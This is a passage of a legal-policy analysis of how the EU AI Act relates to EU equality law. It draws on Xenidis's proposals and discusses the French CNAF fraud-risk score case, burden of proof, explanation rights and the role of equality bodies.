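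Article 82(1) supports this reading. It applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. The market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems against the Act, must then require the company responsible to remove the risk. The provision would make no sense if compliance guaranteed that a system was harmless. It does not expressly settle how the Act relates to equality law, but together with the limited scope of Article 40 it makes Xenidis's interpretation convincing.

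### Other accounts of the Act's limits

Almada and Petit (2025) are also sceptical of the product-safety model, though for somewhat different reasons. In *The EU AI Act*, they argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two traditions. The difficulties they examine include the tendency of law to lag behind technology and of institutions to keep to familiar methods. They criticise the design of the whole Act and think that its implementation and future EU legislation will have to address the problems. Xenidis is concerned with one right and relies more on existing equality law.

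Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, considers technical rules necessary but concludes that they limit the Act to "a supporting function" within EU non-discrimination law. This is close to Xenidis's thesis, but Kgomosotho is more pessimistic about equality law itself, arguing that a ban on using certain characteristics works only with decision-makers who understand its purpose. A person told to ignore gender knows not to use an obvious substitute, but an algorithm will find one.

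One of Kgomosotho's own examples suggests that equality law can handle algorithmic discrimination better than this. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's advertising algorithm discriminated against women. Women were 85–97% of the users shown advertisements for secretarial jobs, and men were 96% of those shown advertisements for mechanic jobs. The institute applied equality law, not the AI Act. Equality law holds the company responsible for the result, even though the algorithm had no understanding of gender.

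In the student paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) separates bias from discrimination more sharply than Xenidis does, arguing that the Act regulates bias, a technical concept, and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to equality law. Deman also identifies a gap in the Act's treatment of emergent bias, which appears only when a system is in use.

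The division of labour is useful, but the Act does not fully separate bias from discrimination. Article 10 refers to discrimination prohibited by EU law, so providers need some idea of what that law prohibits. The committee drafting the bias standard faces the same difficulty, because specifying any groups or thresholds means taking a position on questions that courts have so far decided case by case.

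## Who can detect and prove discrimination, and what Xenidis proposes

Someone who suspects that an algorithm has discriminated against them needs evidence, and the organisation that uses the system holds most of it. Xenidis thinks neither equality law nor the AI Act does enough about this. A French case over a fraud-risk score illustrates the difficulty.

### The French fraud-risk score

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, uses a risk score to choose whose files to check. Every month the algorithm processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Having a low income, being unemployed and receiving disability benefits all raise the score. According to *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to a minister by the French MP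 Couturier, the program adds up the variables' weights, which range from −0.81 to +0.89, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

In *Algorithmic Governance in Europe*, slides for a 2025 training course, Xenidis counts 41 risk factors, including age, income and marital status. Xenidis writes that single-parent families make up 16% of recipients but account for 36% of on-site checks, and that 95% of these parents are mothers. The slides include no source for the figures.

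On these figures, if inspectors visited 100 of 1,000 families, they would visit 36 of the 160 single-parent families (22.5%) and 64 of the other 840 (7.6%). Single-parent families would therefore be about three times as likely to be visited. The score may not explain the whole gap, because CNAF also selects files when its computer system or a member of staff detects an inconsistency, or when someone outside the agency reports one (CNAF, 2026).

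In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop using the score. Ten more organisations have since joined the case. The claimants allege both direct and indirect discrimination and have asked the court to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

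The claim of direct sex discrimination looks harder to win because some single parents are men, whereas the Court of Justice treated pregnancy as inseparable from sex in *Dekker*. If the judges treat the case as indirect discrimination, CNAF can try to justify the score, for example by showing that single parents' files contain more errors and that it could not find them with a less harmful method.

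### What CNAF disclosed

Campaigners first tried freedom of information requests, but Xenidis reports that these produced only the code of former models and partly redacted lists of variables. On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of its current model. CNAF says it designed this model to reduce the risk of discrimination and left out the most sensitive or contestable variables. It has also set up an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit recipients.

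But the published model had only come into use that month. The claimants are challenging a decision from September 2024, when CNAF was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for the 2018 model on 28 January and was still waiting for a reply when it sent the court further observations in February.

As further evidence, the claimants obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that covers both models and, by their account, acknowledges discriminatory effects. They report that France's ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, confirmed the discrimination in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025. The written stage of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring.

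A coalition with its own lawyers needed more than a year of litigation to gather this material, so a single parent contesting one inspection could hardly have obtained it.

### Why the existing rule on proof falls short

The equality directives already make some allowance for claimants who lack information. A claimant need only establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. A threefold gap in inspections might well be enough to shift the burden of proof.

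Xenidis sees a difficulty in requiring the claimant to find those facts first. According to national experts Xenidis cites, courts sometimes demand a lot at this stage. A parent notified of an inspection may not know that a score prompted it, and even one who knows cannot tell whether couples with similar finances get fewer inspections.

Xenidis calls this second problem "epistemic fragmentation", a term from Milano and Prunkl (2024). Algorithmic systems isolate people and make it hard for them to compare experiences. In an office, women may discover that male colleagues earn more for the same work. Benefit recipients who each receive a separate decision can rarely make such comparisons, yet under equality law they are expected to show that they fared worse than others in a similar situation.

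Equality bodies can investigate a system only if they know it exists, and Xenidis found that they often rely on journalists, specialist campaign groups or informal contacts to tell them.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act should make more information available about high-risk systems once its requirements apply. Article 27 requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights from public bodies, credit-scoring companies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect and the harm they might suffer, and describe human oversight and how people can complain. The organisation sends it to the market surveillance authority and enters a summary in an EU database.

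Article 49 requires providers to register their high-risk systems in the EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them. Article 71 makes most of the database public. A parent could at least learn from an entry for CNAF's score that the system existed. A private employer that screens applicants with AI generally doesn't have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights or register its use, although its supplier must register the product.

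Migration and policing systems go into a closed section of the database, so an asylum seeker could not use it to find out whether software had assessed their documents. Civil society groups have criticised this, and Xenidis adds that even the public section will not be enough to challenge discriminatory systems.

Xenidis considers Article 77 particularly important. As adopted in 2024, it lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain any documentation created under the Act that they need for their work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

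In the French case, testers could run the same files through the model twice, once with the parent listed as single and once as part of a couple. Any difference in the scores would show the effect of family status. They could also compare how often the model selects women and men. Sex is not a special category of data, so this comparison would not need the exception in Article 4a, though a comparison by disability probably would.

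The value of Article 77 depends on what providers write down. Xenidis cites a report for Equinet by Mittelstadt (2025), which points out that technical standards will determine how detailed the documentation is. If a provider records only that it "tested for bias", an equality body will not learn which groups it compared. Individuals and campaign groups have no right of access under Article 77, so they must persuade a public body to act.

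They can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Xenidis notes that the authority has no obligation to investigate. The Act's new documents will also come too late for the French claimants. Even if CNAF's score counts as a high-risk AI system, existing public-sector systems have until August 2030 to comply.

### The withdrawn liability directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped some claimants use the Act in court when seeking damages for harm caused by AI. If a high-risk system was suspected of causing the harm, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duties, though the company could have tried to rebut this.

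The proposal also dealt with causation. Suppose a bank's supplier had failed to set up the risk management that the AI Act requires, and the bank's system then refused a woman a loan. The court could have presumed that the supplier's failure caused the system to produce that result. To benefit, the woman would have had to show three things:

- The supplier had breached a duty of care.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
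- The output had caused the damage.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Xenidis regrets the withdrawal but thinks these conditions would have been serious hurdles for individual victims. The presumption would have connected the supplier's failure to the refusal, but the woman would still have needed evidence that the refusal was discriminatory.

### The right to an explanation

Data protection law offers a partial substitute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telecommunications company refused a woman a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The scoring company cited trade secrets and told her little about how it had reached the result. The information it did disclose suggested that her credit standing was very good.

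The Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the person must be able to understand the explanation. It may be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

Xenidis values this because it gives claimants something to compare themselves with. A bank might have to tell a woman that her score would have been high enough if she had been a man, which would be strong evidence of direct discrimination. Such explanations would help less with indirect discrimination. If the bank said that a different postcode would have changed the result, she would still need statistics on who lives in each area.

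The judgment also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the claimant's. Secrecy can therefore limit what the claimant sees, but the company cannot decide this alone.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether this helps CNAF's claimants depends on how much freedom the inspectors have in practice. Minutes of the agency's ethics group, published by CNAF (2025), record a warning of a real risk that the score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines who is checked, even though a person is involved.

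Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a human takes part in the decision, but only for high-risk systems. Many simple scoring rules would remain outside both rights whenever an official makes the final decision.

### Making discrimination easier to prove

The abstract of Xenidis (2024), in *When Computers Say No*, already distinguishes regulatory, conceptual, doctrinal and procedural gaps in equality law. In the 2025 report, Xenidis proposes easing the burden of proof further, but does not draft a rule or say what a claimant would still have to show.

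The same publication contains a firmer recommendation for Belgium, which comes not from Xenidis but from a summary based on the work of Ine van Zeeland, a consultant to the Council of Europe. The recommendation is to create a legal presumption of algorithmic bias. A rejected loan applicant might then need to show only that the bank had used a scoring system, and the bank would have to produce evidence that the system did not discriminate.

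This would put the burden of proof on the side that has the data. It would also reward organisations that test their systems, because they would have results to show. The main drawback is that a small employer that bought its software might have no access to the test data and could lose a case even if the software was fair. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the claimant to show some sign of disadvantage first, or by requiring suppliers to share their test results. Neither change would help people who do not know that a system was used.

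Xenidis goes further in the training slides. Under the heading "discrimination by design", she suggests that an automated system might count as an instruction to discriminate, which the equality directives already prohibit. Under two other headings, she treats a failure to prevent discrimination as negligence and calls for "reversing legal presumptions" because systems are not neutral.

The slides do not develop these ideas into a legal argument. One possible reading is that an organisation should be responsible for bias it could have foreseen, since the bias of such systems is well known and can affect many people at once. One objection is that someone who gives an instruction normally wants a certain result, while a deployer may not know what its model has learned. The negligence version avoids that objection but needs a standard of reasonable care. If courts took that standard from the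 AI Act, a provider's compliance could become a defence, which would be hard to reconcile with Xenidis's view that compliance with the Act does not displace equality law.

### Equality bodies and collective actions

Because individuals see so little, Xenidis wants institutions to bring more of the cases. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman can already require public administrations to answer its requests for information. Xenidis argues that all equality bodies need strong information rights covering both fully automated systems and those that only assist an official.

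Some equality bodies can also go to court without first finding a victim. The Court of Justice accepted in *Feryn* (2008) that national law may allow this, in a case about an employer that had publicly said it would not recruit immigrants. The same power would be useful against a biased scoring system, which may have thousands of victims who don't know about one another.

Xenidis also supports class actions and other collective complaints. In Belgium, a disabled person and an accessibility group, supported by the equality body Unia, went to court over cars that automatically scan number plates to check parking. A group can share the cost of experts and gather evidence from many people, which partly overcomes epistemic fragmentation. But the group still needs access to the system, as CNAF's opponents found.

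Two EU directives adopted in 2024 strengthen equality bodies' independence, resources and role in access to justice. Member states had until June 2026 to write them into national law. According to their preambles, equality bodies should have the staff and technology to assess automated systems. A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duty, so whether equality bodies get these resources depends largely on national budgets. The Belgian summary describes Belgium's equality bodies and supervisors as short of money, staff and technical expertise. Without more of all three, they could be unable to analyse the documents they receive, even with a right to request them. Xenidis suggests cooperation with data protection authorities, researchers and campaign groups, which would spread the work but also take staff time.

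Better evidence will not help if the law does not recognise the harm. Apart from the 2023 directive on pay transparency, EU equality directives do not fully recognise intersectional discrimination. Xenidis therefore asks member states to prohibit it explicitly where they have not done so. A disabled single mother whose risk score rises with each of these characteristics could then ask a court to consider them together.

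### Wider transparency and the option not to deploy

Xenidis criticises the Act's transparency duties for covering only high-risk AI. A public register could also include simpler scoring systems, which may affect people just as much. In Finland, public administrations must already publish information about their automated decision-making and tell people when they use it for a decision.

Authorities sometimes resist disclosure because they fear that people will game the system. This concern is reasonable for some fraud indicators, such as a suspicious pattern of transactions, but weaker for age or disability, which people cannot easily change to lower their score. CNAF's decision to publish its code also suggests that a fraud-detection system can operate quite openly.

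Finally, Xenidis wants public bodies to consider whether to use a system at all. They should count the full cost, including bias tests, training for caseworkers and a way for people to seek redress. If the system is too risky or expensive, they should not deploy it. Xenidis also asks whether the technology might do more good by finding people who do not claim benefits they are entitled to. CNAF says its current model does some of this, since the checks also identify money it owes to recipients.

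CNAF could also choose files at random. According to the ethics group's minutes, the agency will find it difficult to avoid a debate about this. With random selection, single-parent families would receive about 16 of every 100 visits instead of 36. Inspectors would probably find fewer errors per visit, and the size of the drop also matters for the court case. If inspectors find only slightly more errors with the score than with random checks, CNAF will struggle to show that the score is necessary.
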